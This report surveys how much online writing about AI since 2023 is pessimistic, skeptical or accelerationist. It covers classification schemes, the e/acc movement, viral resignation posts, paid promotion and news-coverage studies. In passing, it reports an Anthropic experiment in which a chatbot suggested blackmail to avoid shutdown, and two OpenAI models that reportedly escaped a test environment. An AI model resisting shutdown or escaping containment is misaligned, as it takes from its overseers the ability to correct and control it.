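# How much online writing about AI since 2023 is pessimistic, skeptical or accelerationist

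## The three positions and what it means to count them

Online writing about artificial intelligence (AI) has multiplied since the chatbot ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and much of the argument in it takes one of three positions. Pessimistic writers warn that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity. Skeptical writers say that AI is overhyped or that it is already harming people. Accelerationist writers want companies to build AI faster and with few restraints. The balance between them matters because it bears on who influences the public and governments. A newer reason is that developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly on text from the web, which includes this writing about AI.

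People who ask which kind dominates tend to give one of two answers. The first is that doom does. Readers click on and share frightening stories more than reassuring ones, the reasoning goes, so writers produce more of them and other people copy and discuss them. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who studies technology coverage, makes this claim about journalism in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. She writes that dystopian depictions of AI have far outweighed utopian ones, and cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13 percent were about helpful or otherwise positive uses. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (October 2023), called the view that AI threatens human existence the "loudest perspective" in the debate. TechSpot quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia,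 complaining that "90% of the messaging" is about the end of the world and pessimism. His figure is not based on a count, and Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out that he sells more chips when AI grows faster and faces fewer restrictions.

The other answer is that the industry's own promotion dominates. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, gave it in May 2024 in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Responding to Weiss-Blatt by name, he grants that killer-robot stories exist but says research on the whole finds coverage that is led by industry and generally positive. In the institute's study of British news from 2018, nearly 60 percent of articles were prompted by industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities.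 Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations". He acknowledges that much of this work predates ChatGPT. Newer studies of individual newspapers fit neither answer well. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found that coverage in three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil up to September 2023 was more critical than the complaint about hype would suggest. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found a cautious tone in three American dailies, though the tone was warmer when only developers or vendors were talking about their own tools.

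Weiss-Blatt and Nielsen could both be right. She mainly describes which stories are prominent and well read, while he describes who supplies most of the news, and a few alarming pieces can easily stand out more than many product stories. Neither counted the web text used to train language models, which would require deciding what to count.

### What each side holds

The clearest statement of pessimism is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization that warns about advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Most pessimistic writing is less certain, which is why the definition says "may". For example, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance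 of disaster at 10, 20 or even 50 percent, in remarks that Morris cites in *VET* (2026), a paper on how to classify talk about AI. Opponents call pessimists "doomers".

Skeptical writing focuses on AI as it exists now. In March 2023, the Distributed AI Research Institute's (DAIR) *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, named after a well-known critique of language models, responded to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. The statement said, "The harms from so-called AI are real and present", and traced them to the people and corporations that deploy the systems. The wider position includes concerns about bias, surveillance, badly paid data work, the use of creative work without permission and the environmental effects of computing, as well as the view that the technology does not work as advertised. Morris sees a tension, since critics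 often say both that AI is ineffective and that companies are adopting it too fast. Skeptics would see none, because a hiring program that works badly can still keep somebody from getting a job.

Accelerationists see delay as the real danger. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He reasons that AI will prevent deaths, so anyone who slows it down is responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. This camp includes effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that took its name in 2022.

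These positions don't fit on a single line from hostile to friendly because they divide differently over how powerful AI will become and whether to restrain it. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both expect AI to become enormously powerful, which many skeptics doubt, while pessimists and skeptics both want restraints that accelerationists reject. A count that sorts text only into "negative" and "positive" therefore groups Yudkowsky with people who think his fears are science fiction.

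### Three published schemes

Researchers have divided the debate in several ways. *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI* (Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes four narratives, three of which match the positions above fairly closely. In the fourth, "balanced risks", AI poses both existential and immediate dangers, and policies should address them together.

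*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) distinguishes just three groups by how they assess risk: existential-risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars. Oldenburg and Papyshev read one manifesto-like text from each group (by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR, respectively) for its vision of the future, its view of the social order, the role it gives to science and the room it leaves for human choice. They present this as a snapshot of three dominant narratives. Their close reading provides good definitions but no figures for how common each position is.

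Morris instead scores a piece of writing on three dimensions: valence (is AI bad or good?), effectiveness (does it work?) and trajectory (how fast will it improve, spread and have effects?). She defines four narratives by combining these scores. In Hype, AI is good and effective, and change is fast. Doom differs only in that AI is bad. In Denial, AI is bad and ineffective, and change is slow. In Normalcy, AI is neutral to good and moderately useful, and change is slow, as with electricity or the personal computer.

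| Position | Gilardi and colleagues | Oldenburg and Papyshev | Morris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Existential risk | Existential-risk proponents | Doom |
| Skeptical | Real, immediate societal risks | Critical AI scholars | Denial, in part |
| Accelerationist | Effective accelerationist | Accelerationists | Hype, in part |
| No direct match | Balanced risks | (none) | Normalcy |

The two entries marked "in part" are easy to mistake for full matches. Hype in Morris's sense is a forecast, whereas accelerationism is a policy demand. Her examples of Hype include essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both men also signed the 2023 statement she discusses under Doom, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Denial covers only critics who think AI is weak. An article warning that AI works well enough to put illustrators out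 of business is skeptical by the definition used here, but its valence and effectiveness put it on the Doom side of her grid, even though it predicts no deaths.

Morris argues that her scheme improves on the four narratives because it picks out Normalcy, which she thinks Gilardi and colleagues would classify as "balanced risks". That classification is doubtful because their balanced narrative accepts existential risk, while the best-known Normalcy writers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, question whether superintelligence is a meaningful idea. But she is right that a scheme needs somewhere to put such writing. Some of it is skeptical of hype and some takes no side, so anyone counting positions needs a rule for classifying it.

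A deeper objection is that people do not divide into camps. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) disputes the supposed war between AI ethics and AI safety. It argues that the two stereotypes really disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is, but that they also overlap, are divided internally and agree on many policies. It lists other questions on which a person may hold any combination of views, such as whether AI will soon do most paid work and whether open models are dangerous. It adds that talk of extinction can also serve as advertising, because it suggests a powerful product. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), which draws on interviews and millions of articles and posts, likewise treats fixed narratives as forming and dissolving within broader debates. Whether to slow AI down or speed it up is part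 of one of those debates, separate from those about how developers make AI and whether it is a tool or something like a mind.

The objection is strongest against sorting people. Texts are easier to sort, but they can also mix positions. For example, an opinion writer might complain that chatbots make up court rulings and that employers use them anyway to reject job applicants. In the same piece, she might say that the chatbots' makers are racing to build a machine nobody will be able to control, and ask Congress to halt the largest training runs and spend more on AI for cancer screening.

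Under the four narratives, the piece counts as "balanced risks". The three-group scheme has no category for mixed pieces, so a coder who gives most weight to the demand for a halt will group it with the existential-risk proponents, and one who gives most weight to the job applicants will group it with the critical scholars. On Morris's dimensions, the piece is mostly negative and presents AI as weak today but advancing fast. Her diagram merges effectiveness and trajectory into a single axis, so a coder has to choose between Denial and Doom. By the definitions used here, the piece is both pessimistic and skeptical, and the line about cancer screening does not make it accelerationist. A count can allow both labels, so that the shares add up to more than 100 percent, or require a single label, so that the result depends on the rule for choosing. This hardly matters if mixed pieces are rare,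 but if they are common, two honest studies of the same pages could disagree about which position is most common.

### Stance, topic and sentiment

A text's topic is what it is about, its sentiment is its positive or negative tone, and its stance is the position it argues for. Studies often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another.

A short news report might say that a scientist told a Senate committee AI could cause human extinction, and that two senators disagreed. Its topic is extinction, and a program that scores words for tone would probably rate it negative, but its stance is neutral because the reporter takes no side. A keyword search for "extinction" would still count it as pessimistic. Whether that is an error depends on the purpose of the count. Someone studying advocacy would exclude the report, while someone studying what a model learns to associate with AI may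 want to include it, because the words appear in the text whatever the reporter's stance.

A text's tone can also be the opposite of its stance. Andreessen's manifesto, as quoted by Fortune, says deaths caused by slowing AI are "a form of murder", so that passage would get a negative tone score even though Andreessen strongly favors AI. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs in text, gives a clearer example: "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" is cheerful in sentiment but negative in stance toward Trump. A stance also needs a target, as *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) stresses. "Negative about AI" is too vague to code, so coders need a more specific position, such as "in favor of slowing AI development".

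*Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) tested how well the correct sentiment labels for a set of tweets could predict their stance labels. In one version, the researchers also supplied whether each tweet's opinion was about the target, meaning the subject on which stance was being judged. They measured the results with an F-score, which is out of 100 and combines recall (the share of relevant texts a method catches) with precision (the share of its catches that are relevant). On one of their averages, the score was 61.0 when the opinion was about the target and 15.7 when it was about something else. Arguments about AI are full of feelings about something other than AI, such as an accelerationist's anger at regulators or a skeptic's anger at chief executives.

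Many of the best-known figures on the balance of writing about AI measure tone. According to Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), 46 percent of the news articles about generative AI that Gilardi and colleagues analyzed were negative. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, from the commercial media monitor Carma, found 57 percent of coverage positive in 12,000 articles from 2025. The two studies cover different periods and samples, so they need not conflict. But tone doesn't identify which position an article takes. Articles about deepfake pornography and about extinction are both negative, and a cheerful story about a chip order is positive even if no one in it calls for less regulation.

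### Volume, reach and the denominator

Weiss-Blatt's best evidence concerns readership. Freethink reports that Steve Rose, a Guardian journalist, said in mid-2023 that the newspaper's article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its article on best-case scenarios. The articles differed in reach, meaning how often people view or share a text, but in volume, meaning how much text exists, there was one of each. Reach can increase volume when readers quote, answer and repost what they have read. The claim that viral writing about AI doom skews the training data depends on this effect, which is plausible, but the Guardian anecdote gives no evidence for it.

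Volume is the closer measure of what a language model learns from. In the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from the web. Most open corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers filter and reweight those pages, so even volume on the web is only a first approximation of what the model is trained on. The model processes text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and the type of writing with the most documents may not have the most tokens. If a corpus holds 100 product pages of 150 words and 10 forum essays of 6,000 words, the product pages make up 91 percent of the documents but 20 percent of the tokens.

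Most writing about AI argues for none of the three positions. It consists of product pages, tutorials, earnings reports, course notes and job advertisements. No study cited here counts these across the web, but news coverage gives some indication. Carma found that automation and decision support alone made up 44 percent of the coverage it examined. Someone who writes a page selling scheduling software assumes that AI is useful but doesn't argue about how fast anyone should build AI or under what rules. The page therefore takes none of the three positions, although some would count all such material as promotion and therefore as accelerationist.

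The percentages depend on the choice of denominator. For example, a sample of 1,000 pages that mention AI might contain 40 that are skeptical, 35 pessimistic, 25 accelerationist and 900 none of these. Pessimistic pages are then 3.5 percent of the whole sample. They are 35 percent of the pages that take one of the three positions, where skepticism is the most common, and 58 percent of the pages that are either pessimistic or accelerationist. All three percentages are correct, but a reader who saw only the last would conclude that pessimism is the dominant view.

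Rarity also makes measurement harder. Nobody can read billions of pages, so researchers use a classifier, a program (often a language model) that assigns each text to a category. If 1 percent of a million pages are pessimistic, and the classifier catches all of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will return 10,000 real cases and 9,900 false ones. Keyword lists have a further weakness, because the camps describe their worries in different words. Schneier on Security notes that one camp talks about safety, another about ethics or integrity, and a third about security. The words also change. Freethink describes pessimists moving from "human extinction" and "superintelligence" toward the language of national security, and a search using a 2023 keyword list would show that move as a decline in pessimism.

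## How each kind of writing grew from 2022 to 2026

Accelerationist writing has the clearest starting date of the three kinds. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter (now X) user called Beff Jezos announced its best-known movement, e/acc, with the words "Introducing effective accelerationism" and invited others to join. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay sympathetic to the movement, quotes some early replies. Several people asked what e/acc was, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, a frequent critic of the tech industry, called its supporters "absolutely bonkers". The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whose members worry that AI could end humanity.

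The founders of e/acc talked at least as much as they wrote. In December 2023, The Free Press reported that Jezos and another pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord, had begun hosting live audio discussions on Twitter in May 2022 for fewer than ten people, and that by then they drew up to 10,000 listeners a few times a week. This is the steepest growth figure for e/acc, but The Free Press gives no source for it, and it measures the audience for live audio rather than the amount of writing.

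E/acc had few core texts. On July 10, 2022, Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on Substack. They start from a contested physics theory that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and disperse energy. They argue that life does this well and that intelligence helps life do it better. They also consider capitalism a form of intelligence, because competition moves resources to whatever is most useful to civilization. In their view, such a system adapts by trying many things at once, so regulators who reduce that variety slow its adaptation. They conclude that people should help the process along, even if intelligence eventually leaves biological bodies behind.

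One reader replied with a story about a doctor who won't treat a cancer patient because the universe wants her nutrients back. The objection is fair, because a physical tendency doesn't tell anyone what they ought to do. But not everyone who took up the e/acc label cared about the physics. Dodds reported in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* in early 2024 that one investor said e/acc was about solving the problems at hand for him.

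Reletter's newsletter directory lists only two issues of *Beff's Newsletter*. That is very little writing for someone with 67,100 Twitter followers in late 2023, according to Santiago Cortés in *E/acc rising*. Other founders published elsewhere, so the newsletter is only part of the movement's output.

Many people first saw e/acc as a tag in someone's profile. The Irish Times noticed it "popping up" there in September 2023, and named Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, among those who had added it. Santiago Cortés found at least seven variants of the label and quoted an editor who was seeing it on more and more profiles. None of them counted the profiles. Roose wrote in *The Automation Race* that he first dismissed the movement as a "fringe novelty" and reconsidered when Andreessen and other prominent figures started to appear in its audio discussions. His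 account is evidence of who joined, but it gives little evidence of how many people did.

Reported in-person attendance was modest. Dodds mentions a gathering of about 65 people and a club night in November 2023 that drew hundreds. Malcolm Collins, a leader of a movement for higher birth rates, looked for allies in e/acc and told Dodds that it didn't seem to have conferences, meetings or foundations.

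On October 16, 2023, Andreessen published the position's best-known text, the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz. In about 5,200 words, he listed Jezos and Bayeslord among its "patron saints". In the opening lines, which 404 Media quotes, he complains that people are told technology takes their jobs, increases inequality and ruins the environment. He repeats these skeptics' charges to reject them, but a keyword search for them would count the manifesto as skeptical.

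A month later, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Many e/acc supporters treated the episode as a battle against "doomers", although a person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part. According to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, this was when the phrase "effective accelerationism" began to enter the mainstream. The Free Press quoted an unnamed source who said that almost all of the 770 employees who threatened to quit unless Altman returned had the e/acc mindset, but that is one person's opinion.

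In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and now ran an AI hardware startup called Extropic. Verdon then announced that the company had raised $14.1 million.

### Did accelerationism fade or lose its label?

By 2026, some people who had followed e/acc online were calling it dead. They said the craze had peaked by the summer of 2024 and that hardly anyone on X or the technology podcasts still mentioned it. They gave no counts of profiles or posts, so these are impressions, as were most reports of the movement's rise. Another possibility is that governments and companies began voicing its policy demands without using the label. That is easier to check, because speeches and policy documents have dates.

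Such language was common in Washington in 2025. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Michael Kratsios, who led the White House science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". In July, President Trump presented his AI Action Plan at a Washington event that Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, called a "victory lap" for accelerationists. She traced their worldview to Andreessen's manifesto and wrote that it had almost entirely displaced the people who worked on AI ethics and safety under President Biden. Tech Policy Press also linked the second Trump administration to accelerationist ideas, including Verdon's.

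Companies changed their language as well. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, observes that AI companies spent 2023 insisting they were "pro-regulation" and later recast regulation as a barrier to innovation. In January 2026, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warned that America could lose the AI race because of too much "pessimism" (Bove 2026). That month, Andreessen Horowitz reposted its 2023 podcast episode *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

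This doesn't prove that officials got their views from e/acc. Businesses opposed regulation long before 2022, and the officials argue from economic growth and competition with China, without mentioning thermodynamics. The label may never have fitted the position well. Nadia Asparouhova, a writer who follows the subculture, told Marketplace after the 2024 election that e/acc was "almost like an umbrella term" for several smaller ones. The founders and the officials both demanded building faster with fewer rules, which is how this report defines accelerationist text. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI*, an October 2025 editorial in *Science*, said this demand had "gained traction" over the previous three years, but it gave no count either.

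The demand then lost support in government. Platformer reported in May 2026 that the administration was considering formally reviewing AI models before release, a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had mocked. The officials had become alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic model good at finding ways to break into software. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote of "accelerationists' declining influence". 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* made the same point in its headline ("decel", short for decelerationist, is an e/acc insult). Leicht, in *Failing the Future*, saw a new OpenAI policy blueprint as a marked departure from the company's earlier position, and suggested that maximal accelerationism had become "more luxury belief than policy platform".

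Speeches and documents show that people were still making the accelerationist demand at least a year after the label "e/acc" seems to have faded, though the label's decline has not been measured. A fall in its use would be weak evidence of how much accelerationist text people were writing, because a search for "e/acc" would miss Vance's speech in Paris.

### Pessimistic writing and the resignation posts

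Pessimists were writing about AI online long before e/acc began. According to The New Atlantis, MIRI's focus on the risks of AI dates to 2005. In 2006, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started a blog that led to LessWrong, a forum where people worried about AI have gathered ever since. When ChatGPT came out, pessimists had about 16 years of posts online, and e/acc was six months old.

Two open letters brought the position to a much larger public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction, signed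 by leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hinton left Google the same month to speak freely about the risks.

Signature counts measure how many people agree with a text, not how much writing it leads to. The March letter itself added a few hundred words to the web, regardless of how many people signed it. The news stories, interviews and rebuttals that followed added more, but the signature count doesn't measure how many there were.

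The same is true of the most striking numbers for pessimistic writing, the view counts of posts by researchers who left AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026) compared three of these counts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

| Writer | Company | Date | Views | Period of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million | not stated |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million | 48 hours |
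| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | over 100 million | "within days" |

Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma warned that "the world is in peril". Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's and about 100 times as many as Sharma's.

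Differences in timing don't explain the gap. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) dates Coxon's resignation to September 8, and Lichtenberg published on September 10, so Coxon's count covers about as many hours as Sharma's. Leike's may cover a much longer period, which would make the true gap wider. The figures are a weaker measure of how many people read the posts. Lichtenberg at one point describes the 100 million views as 100 million accounts, but one person can view a post several times or scroll past without reading it.

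Others had made Coxon's argument before. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier departures or mass statements since 2023. In one of them, a July 2026 letter, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. But Coxon got unusual support from people who still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of its safety teams, backed him publicly and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days.

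Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the difference in reach. The first is that Coxon was addressing people who already distrusted AI companies, because the public had turned against the industry over data centers. There was hardly any organized opposition to data centers when Leike resigned. Three polling and research organizations found that a majority came to oppose them in February and March 2026, around the time of Sharma's post. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that September, 64 percent of respondents said that building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about electricity rates.

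The second explanation is a cascade. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a claim can seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, which leads more of them to repeat it. In a related model, people see how many others have already endorsed a belief and copy them instead of relying on their own judgment. Something as trivial as the hour of posting, or which large account shares the post first, can start a cascade. True and false warnings can both spread this way, so Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his being right.

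As Lichtenberg says, both explanations could be true, but three posts are too few to show how much each contributed. The first would gain support if other hostile posts about AI, including ones unrelated to extinction, also reached far more people in the summer of 2026 than a year earlier, but he doesn't make that comparison. People can also be angry about electricity bills without fearing superintelligence.

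The surge also prompted other people to write, some of them in opposition to Coxon's side. Duncan's long essay appeared eight days after the resignation. He opens by telling readers that if they have recently started to worry about AI and the end of the world, a resignation letter is probably the reason, then attacks the community that has spread such warnings. His essay is many times longer than the pessimistic post that set it off. Measuring whether viral pessimistic posts lead mostly to more pessimism would require counting the replies as well.

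### Skeptical writing

The growth of skeptical writing is the hardest of the three to follow because skeptics have no founding tweet and no tag for their profiles. Much of the early record consists of replies to the other two camps. DAIR answered the FLI letter in the same month with a statement that put present harms ahead of hypothetical ones. Critics also wrote about e/acc when it became famous. The Irish Times column of September 2023 warned that a tech billionaire's utopia might not suit workers who had lost their jobs to AI or minorities harmed by biased systems. After the OpenAI crisis, Citation Needed described both effective altruism and effective accelerationism as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's usual impulses.

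The philosopher Émile Torres wrote one of the longer critiques, *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, for Truthdig. Torres told Dodds that the argument between the two movements was "a family dispute" that left out the questions AI ethicists ask about bias, discrimination and the environment. Dodds added complaints from outside academic ethics, namely that generative AI already seemed to be putting people out of work and helping scammers, and that its makers had trained it on vast amounts of copyrighted work without permission or payment.

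These articles show that skeptics were active and what they objected to, but not how much they wrote. Goldman's report that the ethics camp had lost its place in Washington by mid-2025 is about influence rather than volume. The data-center figures measure public opinion and political action. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll both found at least 71 percent opposed to a data center in their own area, more than opposed a nuclear plant. The research group Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. Opposition on that scale must have generated many posts, petitions and local news stories, but the figures don't show how many of them argue a skeptical position. A report on a zoning vote, for example, may take no side.

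Surveys also suggest that the public's worries are closer to the skeptics' than to the pessimists'. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, in which people ranked existential risk last among their concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. The finding is more persuasive because the group had an interest in the opposite result. But it doesn't show how much is written about each concern, since a few hundred committed people can write more about extinction than millions who are mildly worried about their jobs and never post.

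Skeptics, accelerationists and pessimists all believe that the other side has the louder voice. At least some of them must be wrong, and people who spend their days reading their opponents are badly placed to judge. Among the skeptics, Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, complained in September that mainstream discourse now treats it as settled fact that AI is the most transformative technology of all time. She included predictions of both promise and threat, so in her account pessimists and accelerationists are both winning. Her example was SpaceX, which had made the approach of superhuman AI a major part of its pitch to investors. Among accelerationists, e/acc's early members met partly to complain about the emerging view of AI as a looming threat, according to Roose, and Huang has made much the same complaint. Andrea Miotti, who runs the safety group ControlAI,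 told the Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap" about the danger.

### Paid promotion

Some of this writing exists because donors funded it. Sacks made the largest accusation in November 2025, when he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by wealthy effective altruists. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced Sacks's argument to Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk. She estimates that donors have spent more than $1 billion in total, most of it from a small group, and calls the resulting movement "top down".

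The billion dollars covers all spending on studying or reducing the risk, including technical research that few people outside the field will read. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest donor according to Weiss-Blatt, has funded such research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacks also pointed to a survey in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That difference could have many causes, and he offered no evidence that American donors were the main one. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, rather than what the billionaires talk about.

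Direct spending on online persuasion is easier to measure, and the known amounts are far smaller. The Inquirer reported in 2026 that FLI had funded 30 projects since starting a program for digital creators the year before. The program's application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month, which would come to $1.2 million over a full year, about 0.1 percent of Weiss-Blatt's total. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in Berkeley, supported about a dozen creators and required that 60 percent of their work during the program deal with AI's effects on society.

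A group with a modest budget can still reach a large audience by paying channels that already have one. ControlAI's own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science program SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

Changing a video's title can add millions of views while adding almost nothing to the amount of pessimistic material online. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, told the Berkeley fellows about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to reach 10 million views.

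Sponsorship doesn't guarantee a pessimistic message either. Fellows could meet the Frame rule with videos about automation at work, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, mainly discusses AI in connection with jobs. Some videos that safety groups pay for explain how fast AI is improving and never mention extinction. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Counting every sponsored video as pessimistic would overstate how much pessimistic content the money produced.

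On the industry's side, the Inquirer reports that Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump have backed super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. They accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. Sacks has started his own super PAC. The Inquirer calls the industry-backed committees "deep-pocketed" but doesn't give their budgets or list what they have published, and its report on paid creators covers only the safety groups. Its figures therefore can't show which side pays for more persuasion. The industry can also publish through channels it already owns, such as Andreessen Horowitz's website and podcast, and lists of sponsored posts don't include that kind of promotion.

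## Counts of news coverage

Researchers have measured news articles more than any other writing about AI. Archives such as ProQuest and Factiva hold dated articles, so a team can search for "artificial intelligence", download the results and have people or programs sort them. Teams have sorted articles by danger, harm, benefit or tone, but none of those described here sorted them into pessimistic, skeptical and accelerationist. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence of how common each view is.

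### The months around ChatGPT's launch

News coverage of AI changed quickly after ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares coverage in the six months before and after the release. It draws on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India, but excludes subscription sites such as The New York Times. After duplicates and articles that never mentioned AI were removed, 5,846 articles remained, containing 49,120 sentences about AI.

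Ryazanov and colleagues used semantic frames to find descriptions of AI as a danger. A frame describes a type of situation, with slots for the people and things involved. The Warning frame, for example, has slots for a speaker and a topic. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", "warning" evokes the frame, "artists" fills the speaker slot and the words after "warning" fill the topic slot. A program labeled all the sentences this way. The researchers then chose 19 frames connected with danger, including Warning, Risky Situation, Weapon and Theft, and counted them in each period.

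The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Later articles mentioned AI more often, which made them more likely to contain one. Danger frames also rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of all frames, which the extra mentions don't explain, and warning became three times as common.

A sentence can contain a danger frame without presenting AI as the danger, as one about software that finds weapons in luggage would. Two annotators therefore read 400 of the sentences, half from each period, and judged what part AI played. The share in which AI was the source of danger rose from 35 to 64 percent by one annotator's count and from 31 to 67.5 percent by the other's.

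Much of that increase came from coverage of particular misuses, such as fraud and abuse. Articles about those are skeptical if they take a position at all. Sentences about broad or unspecified threats, which could come from either pessimists or skeptics, also roughly doubled as a share. The share of articles that mention artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, stayed at about 1.9 percent. That share is the closest these counts come to measuring coverage of the kind of AI that pessimists fear.

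Readers may still have noticed more stories about extinction, because the sample grew more than sixfold, from 132 to 842 articles a month, and a topic with a constant share grew by the same factor. The paper's abstract reports a tenfold rise in attention, which its monthly figures don't support. Some of the alarming material was quotation, such as the headline "'Godfather of AI' says AI could kill humans," which Columbia Journalism Review lists among the hyperbolic ones of the time.

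The study's main weakness is its sample of articles, which came from Google's search engine. The search engine may favor recent articles, so the true growth could be smaller. The study also stops in May 2023, so it describes the first reaction to ChatGPT and can't show whether the shift lasted.

### Which harms reach the news

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers a longer period and many more countries. The study used GDELT, a database that tracks online news around the world, to find English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 keywords. It included only national news outlets with a published political bias rating. Paywalls and dead links blocked about three quarters of the articles, which left 42,853 from 168 sites in 27 countries. American outlets published 43 percent of these, and none came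 from Latin American outlets.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, found 16,312 articles that described at least one negative effect of AI. It wrote a one-sentence summary of each effect, for a total of 47,731 summaries. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these by hand, with the following result.

| Category | Summaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 140 | 13.21% |
| Deception or manipulation | 100 | 9.43% |
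| No harm found | 97 | 9.15% |
| Privacy | 72 | 6.79% |
| AI governance | 65 | 6.13% |
| Misuse in critical or regulated work | 57 | 5.38% |
| False or low-quality information | 54 | 5.09% |
| Fundamental rights | 50 | 4.72% |
| Existential | 38 | 3.58% |
| Discrimination or bias | 37 | 3.49% |
| Political use | 37 | 3.49% |
| User experience | 36 | 3.40% |
| Environmental | 18 | 1.70% |
| 18 other categories | 259 | 24.43% |

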